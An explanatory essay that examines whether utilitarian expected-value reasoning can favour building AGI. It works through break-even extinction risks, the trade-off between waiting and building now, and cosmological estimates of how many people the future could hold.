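# Whether utilitarian expected-value reasoning can favour building AGI

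## The question and the quantities in it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that judge an action by the well-being it produces, counting everyone's well-being equally. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Building it might let humanity live far longer and in far greater numbers, but it might also kill everyone. The standard utilitarian way to weigh these prospects is to calculate expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For example, a treatment with a 90% chance of giving a patient ten more years of life and a 10% chance of giving none has an expected value of nine years.

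In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues that this sum has no fixed answer for AGI. His title reverses that of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Decker writes that a utilitarian's decision depends on how likely extinction is, how much well-being humanity would go on producing without AGI, and how much it would produce with it, so a utilitarian "can't categorically say anything at all". He doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

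Decker thinks three considerations favour AGI. Someone who thinks the number of people matters will be inclined to support AGI, he says, because it would encourage humans to spread across the galaxy. Someone who thinks AGI itself has experiences has a further reason to want it. Someone who assigns non-existence a value of zero, rather than a negative value, should also lean towards AGI. A utilitarian can accept all of this as relevant, but the point about numbers relies on Decker's unstated premise that humans could not spread across the galaxy just as well without AGI, or with a safer AGI built later.

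### Where Decker leaves utilitarianism

Decker bases his firm conclusion, that people must develop AGI, on an ethics of his own rather than on that calculation. He starts from his own existence, the one thing he thinks survives the question "but why?". Because he acts, he infers that he is maximising his own well-being. Other people seem to him to be like him. He finds no basis for caring about their welfare in itself, but he can imagine a negotiation among all of them and ask what principles they would agree on.

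Decker argues that people who do not exist yet cannot be parties to a negotiation. A small change in the moment of conception produces a different person, so the people who would live in a world without AGI would not exist in a world that differed from it even slightly. It therefore makes little sense to imagine making them an offer. One could make the offer only to everyone who might ever have existed. He says that would simply be utilitarianism again, and he regards the right answer under utilitarianism as "essentially unknowable". That leaves the preferences of people now alive, who he believes would trade some risk of death for immortality.

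This background explains why Decker calls extinction a mere shuffling of deaths that were coming anyway, a claim that fits poorly with his remarks on utilitarianism. The claim is partly right for the roughly eight billion people alive today, since each of them will die once regardless. It is false on a utilitarian count that includes future people, because extinction also prevents every later life. Decker similarly suggests to utilitarians that if death is itself a negative, its date matters little. But utilitarians ordinarily count the well-being that people experience, and someone who dies at 30 instead of 80 loses fifty years of it. A fixed penalty for each death would also weaken his own point about the galaxy, since every additional person adds one death.

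### What total utilitarianism adds up

Under total utilitarianism, the version of the theory that gives the galaxy its weight, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being across everyone who ever lives. *Population Ethics*, an article in an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives this sum as N × Q, the number of people times their average well-being. A world of 100 people at level 10 is therefore as good as a world of 200 people at level 5, since both total 1,000. Zero on this scale is a neutral life, neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A life above zero makes the world better, apart from anything it does for others.

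On this view, who the people are makes no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's formulation of the idea, the Impersonal Total Principle: other things being equal, the best outcome is the one with the greatest quantity of whatever makes life worth living. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, we count only the interests of people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose. Decker's negotiation among the living is closely related to the person-affecting view.

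The same arithmetic explains why extinction scores zero in these calculations. If nobody lives after a certain date, N is zero from then on, and so is N × Q. Well-being from before the decision is the same under every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. This score leaves out the suffering of those who die and any good years they have before extinction. These amounts are small next to a future of many thousands of years, but they might not be in a calculation confined to people now alive.

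Even with a score of zero, extinction is exactly as bad as the lost future would have been good. According to *Population Ethics*, the most important practical implication of the total view is that civilisation's long-term flourishing matters greatly, and so does reducing threats to human survival, because civilisation may last for billions of years. So the premise that numbers count, which Decker expects to favour AGI, also increases how much is lost if the gamble fails.

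### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Much of the writing on AI risk gives probabilities for existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. It includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ended. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) finds it not completely clear what the term means. One can define it by what actually happens to humanity or by what one could have expected beforehand, and the second kind of definition might refer to lost expected value or to lost potential. Those two losses can differ, since an event that leaves a very good future possible but very unlikely destroys a great deal of expected value and perhaps no potential.

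The distinction matters when using published risk estimates. The philosopher Toby Ord has put the risk from unaligned AI over the next hundred years at about one in ten. As Émile Torres, a philosopher at Case Western Reserve University, points out, this is an estimate for existential catastrophe, and extinction is only one type. Anyone who uses the figure as the chance of extinction overstates that chance. They also assign a value of zero to futures in which billions of people might still have lives worth living, or lives much worse than not existing.

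Humans could also die out without the loss that the broader term describes. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an AI Frontiers opinion piece hostile to utilitarianism, recalls a distinction sometimes drawn at the Future of Humanity Institute, the research group that the philosopher Nick Bostrom led until it closed. There, "x-risk" meant threats to intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "hx-risk" meant threats to humans in particular. If humans vanished and blissful AIs inherited the cosmos, only the hx-risk would have come true. For a total utilitarian, using the zero therefore assumes that either no AI successors carry on a civilisation after humans or the ones that do feel nothing.

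### Five quantities

Decker's parameters become easier to handle with symbols. The table gives the five that the basic comparison needs.

| Symbol | Name | Definition | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Launch risk | The probability that building AGI causes human extinction | This is the chance that switching it on kills everyone. |
| h | Background risk | The yearly probability of extinction from all other causes, in the years before anyone builds AGI | This is the chance that a war, a plague or an asteroid finishes humanity off this year. |
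| V1 | Value with AGI | The value of the future if people build AGI and humanity survives it | This is how much good lies ahead if the gamble comes off. |
| V0 | Value without AGI | The expected value of the future if people never build AGI | This is how much good lies ahead, on average, if nobody ever takes the gamble. |
| λ (lambda) | Cost of delay | The share of the future's total value lost for each year that its start slips | This is what one more year of waiting costs. |

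Building AGI at once has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1, where 1 − p is the chance of surviving the launch and V1 is the value of survival. Not surviving is assigned a value of zero, so it adds nothing to the total. Never building AGI has an expected value of V0.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, treats the danger from AGI as a transition risk, which humanity faces once, when it passes from one condition to another. The term is Ord's, and Bostrom calls the same thing a step risk. Background risk is a state risk, which humanity faces every year that it stays in its current condition. Small state risks add up, so an illustrative rate of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

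Background risk recurs every year, so V0 already includes it. Decker's "flow" of utility is well-being per year, whereas V0 is a stock, the total over all the years humanity can expect to last. If life without AGI produced a steady amount u of well-being each year and h never changed, humanity could expect to last 1/h years, and V0 would be u/h. With h at 0.1% a year, V0 would be a thousand years' worth of well-being. Reducing h to a tenth of that would make V0 ten times larger, even though u stayed the same. Two people who agree completely about the quality of life without AGI can therefore still disagree about V0 by a factor of ten, or a thousand. V1 likewise includes any dangers that remain after a successful launch, but it excludes p, which would otherwise be counted twice.

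Nobody can observe either total. Andreas Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* argues that how much weight to put on reducing extinction risk may depend on exactly how good the future would be, a question he calls, in its full generality, "impossibly grand". Comparing building AGI with never building it requires somewhat less. Doubling both V1 and V0 doesn't change which option has the higher expected value, so a utilitarian needs only an estimate of their ratio. It may be easier to judge that a future with AGI would be ten times as good as one without it than to say how good either would be.

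λ counts only the value lost because a good future starts late. If that future had a fixed end a million years away, starting it one year late would lose about a millionth of its value, so λ would be about 0.000001. The risk that humanity dies out during the year of waiting is already counted in h, so including it in λ would count the same loss twice.

### Now, later or never

For a utilitarian, delaying AGI and never building it have quite different downsides, though public debate often treats them as a single position. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, mentions proposals to pause the development of frontier models together with proposals to ban superintelligent AI altogether. Building now, which means as soon as anyone is able to, takes on the launch risk p at its present level and loses nothing to delay. Building later means accepting h and λ for every year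 of the wait, in the hope that safety research lowers p in the meantime. Never building avoids p entirely but gives up V1 permanently.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He discusses superintelligence and AGI together, and says that his argument does not depend on where one draws the line between them. The patient can have the operation today, wait for a more skilful surgeon while the disease advances, or refuse it. A good reason to wait is not by itself a reason to refuse. Bostrom starts with a simple model of launching immediately or never, then considers when to launch. His paper takes a person-affecting view, so it cannot settle the matter for a total utilitarian. In the preface to the forum version, he says that he set the impersonal analysis aside for future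 work, "which might never get done".

Few people who want AI development to stop explicitly defend "never". Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses. Their position therefore counts as "later". Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, comes closer to "never". It expresses the hope that humans might collectively refuse to permit any technology capable of killing them all.

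*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the usual moral argument for restraint before questioning it. Delay postpones medical breakthroughs and so shortens the lives of some people alive today. On this argument, that loss is negligible compared with lowering the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all future generations. The argument supports building AGI later rather than now, and gives no reason against building it once the risk has fallen far enough.

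Decker compares developing AGI with "stopping AI entirely". Even if he is right that developing it is better, waiting ten or fifty years might be better than either.

Humanity does not choose as one agent, although the reasoning so far has treated it as one. Basu describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Companies acting separately in their own interest can produce the worst outcome for everyone, and one country's restraint may let another pull ahead. A single laboratory can decline to build AGI, but it cannot choose "never" for the whole world, so its expected-value calculation has to include what its rivals will do.

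### Can it, and does it?

One invented case is enough to show that expected-value reasoning can favour building AGI. Suppose V1 is twice V0 and p is 5%. Building is then worth 0.95 × 2, or 1.9 times V0, which is better than never building. If p is 60% instead, building is worth only 0.8 times V0, which is worse. Decker is right in this sense that a utilitarian can say nothing categorical, because the answer depends on numbers that the theory alone does not supply.

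A utilitarian can still give an answer once some numbers are in, just as a surgeon who cannot say categorically that bypass operations are a good idea can still give firm advice to a particular patient. Whether the calculation favours AGI depends on which values of p, h, V1, V0 and λ people have reason to believe, and on whether the evidence for those values is good enough to rely on. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent "could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity", and called any quantitative estimate of the best risk to accept very speculative. That result assumes certain inputs, and someone still has to show that they are right.

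*Suicidal Compassion*, from AI Frontiers, warns that utilitarians in AI companies may judge extinction a risk worth taking if they have to choose between securing human survival and keeping open a vast future of well-being. Its evidence is chiefly the personal and professional ties between senior staff at Anthropic and the effective altruism movement. Those ties may tell us something about the staff's sympathies, but this argument too lacks an estimate of the launch risk or of the benefit of waiting. A total utilitarian who went ahead without such an estimate would be making a mistake by utilitarianism's own standard.

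## When building beats never building, and when it beats waiting

A utilitarian prefers building AGI at once to never building it when the first option has the higher expected value:

(1 − p) × V1 > V0

Dividing both sides by V1 gives 1 − p > V0/V1, which is the same as p < 1 − V0/V1. The launch risk at which the two options tie is the break-even risk, p*:

p* = 1 − V0/V1

If a future with AGI would be twice as good as one without it, p* is 50%. If it would be ten times as good, p* is 90%. If it would be no better, p* is zero, so any launch risk is too high.

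Bostrom applies the same inequality to people alive today, with years of life in place of total well-being. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. After a successful launch they would have about 1,400, because medicine could hold everyone's death rate at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Launching raises their life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, so p* is about 97%. If success added only 20 years to the original 40, p* would be about 33%.

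The same reasoning applies to humanity as a whole. Someone with a constant yearly chance of death m can expect 1/m more years of life, and a humanity with constant yearly background risk h can expect to last 1/h years. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI cut the yearly risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.01%. Humanity could then expect to last 10,000 years instead of 1,000, and p* would be 90% even if the population never grew and life never improved. Bostrom expects this kind of protection because he thinks aligned superintelligence could help people avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

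### Two futures without AGI

Most of the disagreement about p* comes from different assumptions about what humanity would do without AGI. Suppose humanity would settle the galaxy with AGI but never leave Earth without it, and that the Earth-bound future is worth a millionth as much. Then p* is 1 − 0.000001, or 99.9999%. A utilitarian who accepted these assumptions would prefer a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone to never building AGI.

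*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* contains an argument with the same conclusion. Binder reasons that if background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will certainly die out eventually, so any gamble on superintelligence is better than never deploying it. He treats a successful launch as so valuable that nothing before it counts, which amounts to setting V0 to zero. The argument depends on background risk staying above that fixed level for as long as humanity lacks superintelligence. This might not hold if humanity spread to other stars, because a single war or plague could no longer reach everyone.

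Now suppose instead that humanity without AGI has a 90% chance of settling the same galaxy, only later. Call the value of a settled galaxy G and ignore the lateness for the moment. V1 is G and V0 is 0.9 × G, so

p* = 1 − (0.9 × G)/G = 10%

p* does not depend on G, because G cancels out. If the galaxy could hold a thousand times as many people, both the gain from success and the loss from failure would be a thousand times larger, and p* would still be 10%.

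The 90% can be derived from the background risk, h. Assume that settling the galaxy without AGI would take a thousand years of work and would be certain to succeed if humanity survived that long. The probability of settling it would then be (1 − h)^1000. If h is 0.01% a year, that probability is about 90% and p* is about 10%. If h is 0.1% a year, the probability is only about 37% and p* rises to 63%.

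### Whether a larger population favours AGI

Decker's point about numbers was that AGI would encourage humans to spread across the galaxy. To test it, let a be the chance that humanity settles the galaxy without AGI, and b the chance that it does so after a successful launch. If nearly all the value lies in settlement, p* is 1 − a/b, which does not depend on how many people the galaxy could hold.

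So Decker's inference works only if AGI makes the larger population more likely, which is a stronger claim than "encourage" suggests. If AGI is the only way to reach the stars, a is zero and p* is 100%. If a is 90% and b is 95%, p* is about 5%. If a and b are equal, p* is zero, however many trillions of people the galaxy could support.

There is something to be said for his side. Centauri Dreams' *Building an Interstellar Philosophy* (2025), an essay on a site devoted to interstellar flight, doubts whether such voyages will ever have human crews. Propulsion is hard, and so is a closed life-support system that has to run for decades. The site's earlier essay *Starflight* (2013) reports the astronomer Martin Rees's view that interstellar travellers will more likely be non-biological, and adapted for long and solitary exploration. If Rees is right, people might find it very hard to fill the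 galaxy without first creating minds that resemble AGI. (Whether such travellers would add to the utilitarian's total depends on whether they have experiences.)

On the other hand, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that humanity itself could probably launch a settlement of other galaxies in the foreseeable future. The project would involve building Dyson spheres, structures that collect a star's energy, and sending out probes that copy themselves. They say that travel between galaxies would be relatively simple for a civilisation that had already spread among the stars. But their technological assumptions include "improved automation". If this requires machines that can run a construction site around a star without supervision, those machines might well count as AGI, in which case the paper would support Decker after all.

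A utilitarian who is unsure which picture is right can average over both, because V0 is an expected value. Someone who gives equal credence to the Earth-bound future and to the 90% chance of settlement should put V0 at about 45% of V1, which makes p* 55%. p* is above 99% only for someone more than 99% confident that humanity would never settle the galaxy without AGI. The evidence about life support and propulsion falls far short of justifying that confidence, given that people would have centuries to work on both.

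### A reader's reply to Decker

One reader made much the same objection under Decker's post, with numbers. The reader supposed that humanity could fill the galaxy with or without AGI and would then have about 10 billion years at full capacity. AGI would bring a settled galaxy 300 years sooner but would carry a 70% risk of extinction, whereas playing it safe would succeed with 90% probability. Measured in years of a full galaxy, the comparison is

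- with AGI: 0.3 × (10 billion + 300) + 0.7 × 0 = 3,000,000,090
- playing it safe: 0.9 × 10 billion = 9,000,000,000

Playing it safe is about three times as good. The reader added that the answer would be the same even for someone who put the risk from AGI much lower than 70%.

That is true down to a launch risk of about 10%. At 5%, building AGI is worth 9.5 billion years and is the better choice. The 300 years raise p* above 10% by only about three millionths of a percentage point, so a utilitarian could ignore them. The argument depends entirely on the two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reader gave no evidence for either.

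The 0.9 chance of success implies a background extinction risk of about 0.035% a year, if the safe path takes 300 years longer and extinction is the only thing that can go wrong. The reader also assumed that people can settle the galaxy without AGI, that a settled galaxy stays secure for 10 billion years, and that its inhabitants are equally well off on either path. The reader allowed for two exceptions, one where humanity is more likely to die out from something AGI would have prevented than from AGI itself, and one where people who do not exist yet don't count morally.

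Decker's side could dispute the 0.9. If humanity had only a 20% chance of reaching the stars without AGI, going without it would be worth 2 billion years, and building it would be better even with a 70% chance of killing everyone. Or Decker could argue that AGI would make life in the galaxy much better, not just bring it about sooner. If the 0.9 stands, though, justifying a 70% risk would require average well-being to be permanently more than three times as high with AGI as without it. An advantage that lasted a few thousand years, until people caught up by other means, would be as negligible as the reader's 300 years.

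A lower launch risk would also help Decker. With p at 5%, building is better than never building, even on the reader's generous view of life without AGI.

### Scoring non-existence as zero

Decker says that the comparison favours AGI if people's non-existence counts as zero rather than as a negative number. But counting it as zero doesn't by itself favour either option. The derivation of p* already scores extinction as zero, and it yields 10% in one of the two futures above and nearly 100% in the other.

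Perhaps he means only that a negative score would make AGI look worse, but it would make no difference in the reader's example. If a settled galaxy scores 10 and an empty one scores −5, playing it safe is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5, or 8.5. Building AGI with a launch risk of 10% is worth the same, so p* is still 10%. Both options lead to either a settled galaxy or an empty one, so the better option is the one more likely to lead to a settled galaxy.

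Giving extinction a negative score can matter when the alternative to AGI is a small but surviving humanity. Suppose people who stay on Earth score close to zero on this scale and extinction scores −5. Building is then better only if 10 × (1 − p) − 5 × p is above zero, so p* drops from nearly 100% to about 67%. Decker is right about the direction in this case. But people confined to Earth would eventually die out. If extinction is equally bad whenever it happens, never building AGI only postpones the −5, and p* goes back to nearly 100%.

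### The condition for waiting

The reader expected humanity to spread through the galaxy later "in a far safer way", which could include waiting to build a safer AGI. A separate condition applies to waiting.

Suppose that people wait T years and then build. Humanity survives the wait with probability (1 − h)^T. The future still open to it is then worth V1 × (1 − λ)^T, because each year of delay removes a share λ of its value. Write p₀ for the launch risk now and p_T for the launch risk after T years, so that the later launch succeeds with probability 1 − p_T. Waiting is better than building now when

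(1 − p_T) × (1 − h)^T × (1 − λ)^T × V1 > (1 − p₀) × V1

V1 appears on both sides, and dividing by it leaves

(1 − p_T) × (1 − h)^T × (1 − λ)^T > 1 − p₀

V0 doesn't appear in the condition because AGI is eventually built on both paths. The condition also leaves out people's well-being during the wait, which would slightly favour waiting but is tiny compared with the well-being in a future of millions of years.

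Suppose the delay is ten years and λ is one in a million. Humanity has about a 0.1% chance of dying out during the wait if h is 0.01% a year, and about a 1% chance if h is 0.1% a year. The table shows how far the launch risk has to fall over the ten years for waiting to be better than building immediately.

| Launch risk now | Waiting is better if risk falls below this, with h at 0.01% a year | Waiting is better if risk falls below this, with h at 0.1% a year |
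|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.004% |
| 10% | 9.91% | 9.09% |
| 50% | 49.95% | 49.50% |

To justify waiting when the launch risk is 10%, ten years of safety research would have to cut that risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point at the lower figure for h, and by a little under one point at the higher one. The required reduction shrinks as the launch risk rises, because someone with a 50% chance of dying in the launch has less to lose by dying during the wait. With h at 0.1% and p₀ at only 1%, safety research would have to eliminate nearly all the danger, and if p₀ were already below about 1%, even a perfectly safe AGI ten years later would not be worth the wait.

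As a rule of thumb, the launch risk has to fall by about T × (h + λ) × (1 − p₀). Whether it would fall that far is a hard empirical question. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Models of the best time to launch therefore have to assume a rate.

### Where population size comes back in

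As in the galaxy example, the condition for waiting does not depend on the number of future people. Doubling the future population doubles both what humanity would lose by dying in a hasty launch and what it would lose by dying out during the wait, so the ratio between the two losses stays the same.

The size of the future can still matter through λ, and it may well do so in the opposite direction from the one Decker expects. If the future is large because it lasts a long time, a utilitarian has more reason to be patient, because a one-year delay loses a smaller share of its value: about 0.1% for a thousand-year future and 0.0001% for a million-year one. If the future is large because people settle many stars at once, λ depends on how quickly resources become unreachable during the delay. Bostrom bases his well-known exchange rate between delay and extinction risk on physical estimates of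 that kind.

A delay might also change what sort of civilisation eventually gets built. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett notes that the utilitarian argument for long delays assumes that our descendants would build an equally valuable civilisation however late they started. He finds this hard to reconcile with worries about giving AI the wrong values. If human values are fragile, he argues, thousands of years of cultural and biological change could also change them for the worse. A utilitarian who shares this concern should use a larger λ. The adjustment probably has little effect on the case for a ten-year delay but could be decisive for a delay of ten thousand years.

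Building now is the best choice only if it beats both never building and waiting, and a large V1 helps only with the first comparison. Suppose that AGI is the only way to reach the stars and the launch risk is 50%. Building now is then far better than never building. But if h is 0.01% a year and a decade of research would cut the launch risk to 49%, waiting is better still. So even where Decker's argument from population works, it doesn't show that building now is the best choice.

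### Whether "never" is a real option

Most campaigners for a halt ask for a conditional one. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the statement calls for a prohibition "until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely" and strong public support. The paper also cites polling in which 64% of Americans took a similarly conditional view.

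Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into effect. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in the field, but even they propose only to postpone superintelligence, "potentially" for decades, until developers can build it safely. Their agreement would also stop AI development short of any AGI that could automate AI research. At the short end of the range, Gan describes current proposals for pacing AI development with a delay of about a year or two.

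AGI might never be built even if nobody chooses that outcome. Barnett expects a temporary moratorium would tend to be extended, because he sees no way for a company to strictly prove a new system safe. He gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

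Permanently preventing AGI from being built is much harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the two countries agreed to pause but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a worldwide agreement led by both powers, but concede that the political will for one does not yet exist.

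Technical progress would also weaken any ban. The draft treaty forbids training runs that use more than 10^24 operations. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett thinks that this amount should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI, and he put its cost in 2023 at around $1 million. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms as well as the use of chips. Barnett finds a permanent ban so unattractive because it would require policing both, and he suspects that keeping one in place for more than a few decades would take something like a global police state.

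He admits that his estimate of what enforcement requires is uncertain. But even a fairly strong ban could fail in the long run. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have only about a 13% chance of lasting a century. A utilitarian who votes for "never" would then mostly be voting for AGI to be built later, at a date and by a builder that nobody has chosen. That builder might inherit decades of safety research, or might be whichever government or company cared least about the rules. An attempt at "never" could be worth more or less than V0, depending on which of these is more likely, and any harm done by enforcement lowers its value.

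## Physical estimates of how many people the future could hold

A utilitarian who compares building AGI now with building it later can ignore the absolute size of the future, but not λ, the rate at which it shrinks during the wait. Physics gives some idea of λ. It also limits V1, because people need energy and somewhere to live.

Bostrom made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2003, in an argument about what he called astronomical waste. Starlight that goes unused today can never support anyone, so he estimated how many lives humanity loses for each second it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

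### Lives lost to each second of delay

Bostrom took the supercluster to contain about 10^13 stars. He supposed that an average star could support 10^10 biological people, slightly more than now live on Earth, for a total of 10^23. If each of them lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10^23 fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so that is some 30 trillion fewer lives for each second of delay. Bostrom gives a more cautious figure of over ten trillion.

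His larger estimate is for simulated people. He assumed that a planet-sized computer, built with advanced nanotechnology, could draw enough power from one star for 10^42 operations a second. A typical estimate of the human brain's processing power is 10^17 operations a second or less, so each star could power 10^25 simulated minds and the supercluster 10^38. With Bostrom's rounding, that is about 10^29 lives a second. The estimate assumes that simulated brains have experiences, and that simulating their surroundings takes little extra computation. Both estimates assume that the lives would be worth living.

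He also mentions a figure of 10^46 lives per century, based on the rate at which usable energy runs down. He prefers not to rely on it because it assumes that people could use all of that energy, which no known technology comes close to doing.

Bostrom argues that, for a standard utilitarian, maximising expected well-being amounts in practice to minimising existential risk, even though such numbers seem at first to give an overwhelming reason to settle space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people today could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

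To reproduce his figure, suppose that the supercluster could support a constant population for one billion years. Starting 10 million years late loses 10 million/1 billion, or 1%, of the total. Cutting the chance of losing everything by one percentage point gains 1% of the total, so the two balance. The cost of delay is then

λ = 1%/10 million years = 0.000000001 a year

or one part in a billion. If the supercluster stayed habitable for longer than that, λ would be smaller still.

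The future in this example holds 10^30 biological people. A ten-year delay loses 10^22 of them, and an extra percentage point of extinction risk loses 10^28 in expectation, a million times as many. Counting simulated people instead multiplies both losses by 10^15, so the ratio between them stays the same.

This λ measures delay in settling space, which may differ from delay in building AGI. If building AGI ten years later put off settlement by only one year, the loss per year of waiting for AGI would be a tenth as large.

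### Galaxies that move out of reach

Delay also reduces the number of galaxies people could ever reach, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. That radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the reachable volume shrinks each year by about 3/16.5 billion, or roughly one part in 5 billion. The region holds about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year.

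A delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, a delay of 100 million years about 2%, and a delay of around a billion years 20%. These proportions hold for ships at almost any speed above 2% of the speed of light. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of surviving until departure by one part in 5 billion. In an earlier book, *The precipice* (2020), he considers whether the receding galaxies justify a "grand strategy of haste" and concludes that they don't.

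Expansion alone therefore gives a λ of about 0.2 parts in a billion, a fifth of Bostrom's figure. His figure covers lost time in each galaxy and Ord's covers lost galaxies, so a cautious utilitarian could use their sum, 1.2 parts in a billion.

Even that may be too high. Stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, but dropping matter into black holes converts 5.7% of its mass to energy. Ord notes that if a later civilisation could get energy in a similar way, the starlight lost in the meantime would hardly matter. Simulated people might even gain from waiting, because computing takes less energy in a colder universe. Ord offers this gain only as an upper bound, since hardware might not work at such low temperatures.

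All of Ord's figures rely on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. He says that this is not settled science and that these limits might not apply without accelerating expansion. But λ would matter over a ten-year wait only if the estimates were enormously wrong. The earlier table of break-even risks used a λ of one in a million, about a thousand times higher than these estimates imply, and h still accounted for nearly all of the loss from waiting.

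### How many people each region could hold

Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how many galaxies humanity could reach with probes that coast after launch. They calculated how far a probe leaving now could travel in an expanding universe, then multiplied the volume within that distance by the average density of bright galaxies. The probes could reach about 116 million galaxies at 50% of the speed of light, 762 million at 80%, and 4.1 billion at 99%. Ord's total of 20 billion is higher because he counts every galaxy that light could reach and assumes a higher density of galaxies.

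Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimates how many people might live in such places, starting with Earth. From the fossil record and the lifespans of other mammals, he takes a million years as a reasonable natural lifespan for humanity. The United Nations expects a population of about 11 billion in 2100. If the population stays at that level for a million years and each person lives about a century, the total is about 10^14 (100 trillion) lives. That lifespan for humanity also implies a natural extinction risk of about one in a million a year, which is a thousand times Bostrom's λ.

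For the Solar System, Newberry scales the population in proportion to available energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, which he estimates could support 20 quintillion people (2 × 10^19). This population might last from a million years to the five billion that the Sun has left in its present phase. He treats every duration in that range as equally likely, which gives an average of 2.5 billion years and about 10^27 lives.

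Newberry's third scenario is a settled Milky Way, where new stars will keep forming for about ten trillion years. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses all three of Newberry's scenarios, and the table gives its totals for biological and digital people. The last row contains Bostrom's 2014 estimates for the reachable universe, which Newberry cites as minimums.

| Region settled | Years of habitation assumed for biological people | Biological lives | Digital lives |
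|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 1 million | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 2.5 billion | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 1 billion | 10^35 | 10^58 |

The estimate of how many biological people all the reachable galaxies could hold is lower than the estimate for the Milky Way alone because the two use different assumptions. *How big is the cosmic endowment*, which reproduces Bostrom's reasoning, assumes that a tenth of stars have a habitable planet and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. Newberry considers a billion people per star system far too low. Multiplying the Milky Way figure by Ord's 20 billion galaxies would give about 10^46 biological lives, a hundred billion times Bostrom's minimum.

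### Capacity and actual population

The table shows how many people the available energy and planets could support, but that many people may never exist. Greaves and MacAskill note that richer societies tend to have fewer children, and that some writers expect the world's population to level off around 2100 and then fall, however many people Earth could support. A civilisation might also survive in space for billions of years and still prefer to leave most of the galaxy empty.

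Multiplying each capacity by the probability that people will reach and fill it gives an expected population. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, do this for Earth alone. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives 10^14 expected lives, the same total that Newberry reaches by a different method.

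When an estimate includes space settlement, the largest scenario tends to dominate the total. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way with biological people adds 10^32 expected lives. Newberry's overall estimate is about 10^30, a hundredth of that contribution. The totals depend heavily on probabilities that nobody has measured.

The comparison with never building AGI also depends on such probabilities. If the same population would fill the galaxy on either path, its size cancels out of the break-even risk p*, as in the earlier galaxy example. The break-even risk then depends on humanity's chance of settling the galaxy without AGI, and the table contains no evidence about that chance.

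### Whether settlement needs AGI

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan relies on machines that copy themselves and on some form of AI. They think people could plausibly have both within a few thousand years. They also consider alternatives to conventional robots, such as reprogrammed living cells or modified animal brains, that might do the same work. A ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory would also count as a self-copying probe, though an impractical one weighing thousands of tons.

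"Eternity in six hours" also cites a self-copying probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980. It would need only basic AI, but it would weigh 500 tons and take 500 years to copy itself. Launching 30-gram machines to every reachable galaxy would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy output. Launching 500-ton machines instead would take about 750 to 11,400 years of that output.

At a λ of 1.2 parts in a billion, losing 11,400 years would reduce the future's value by only about a thousandth of one percent. Humanity could settle the galaxies very inefficiently without AGI and still obtain nearly all the value of settling them well, provided it survived the extra years.

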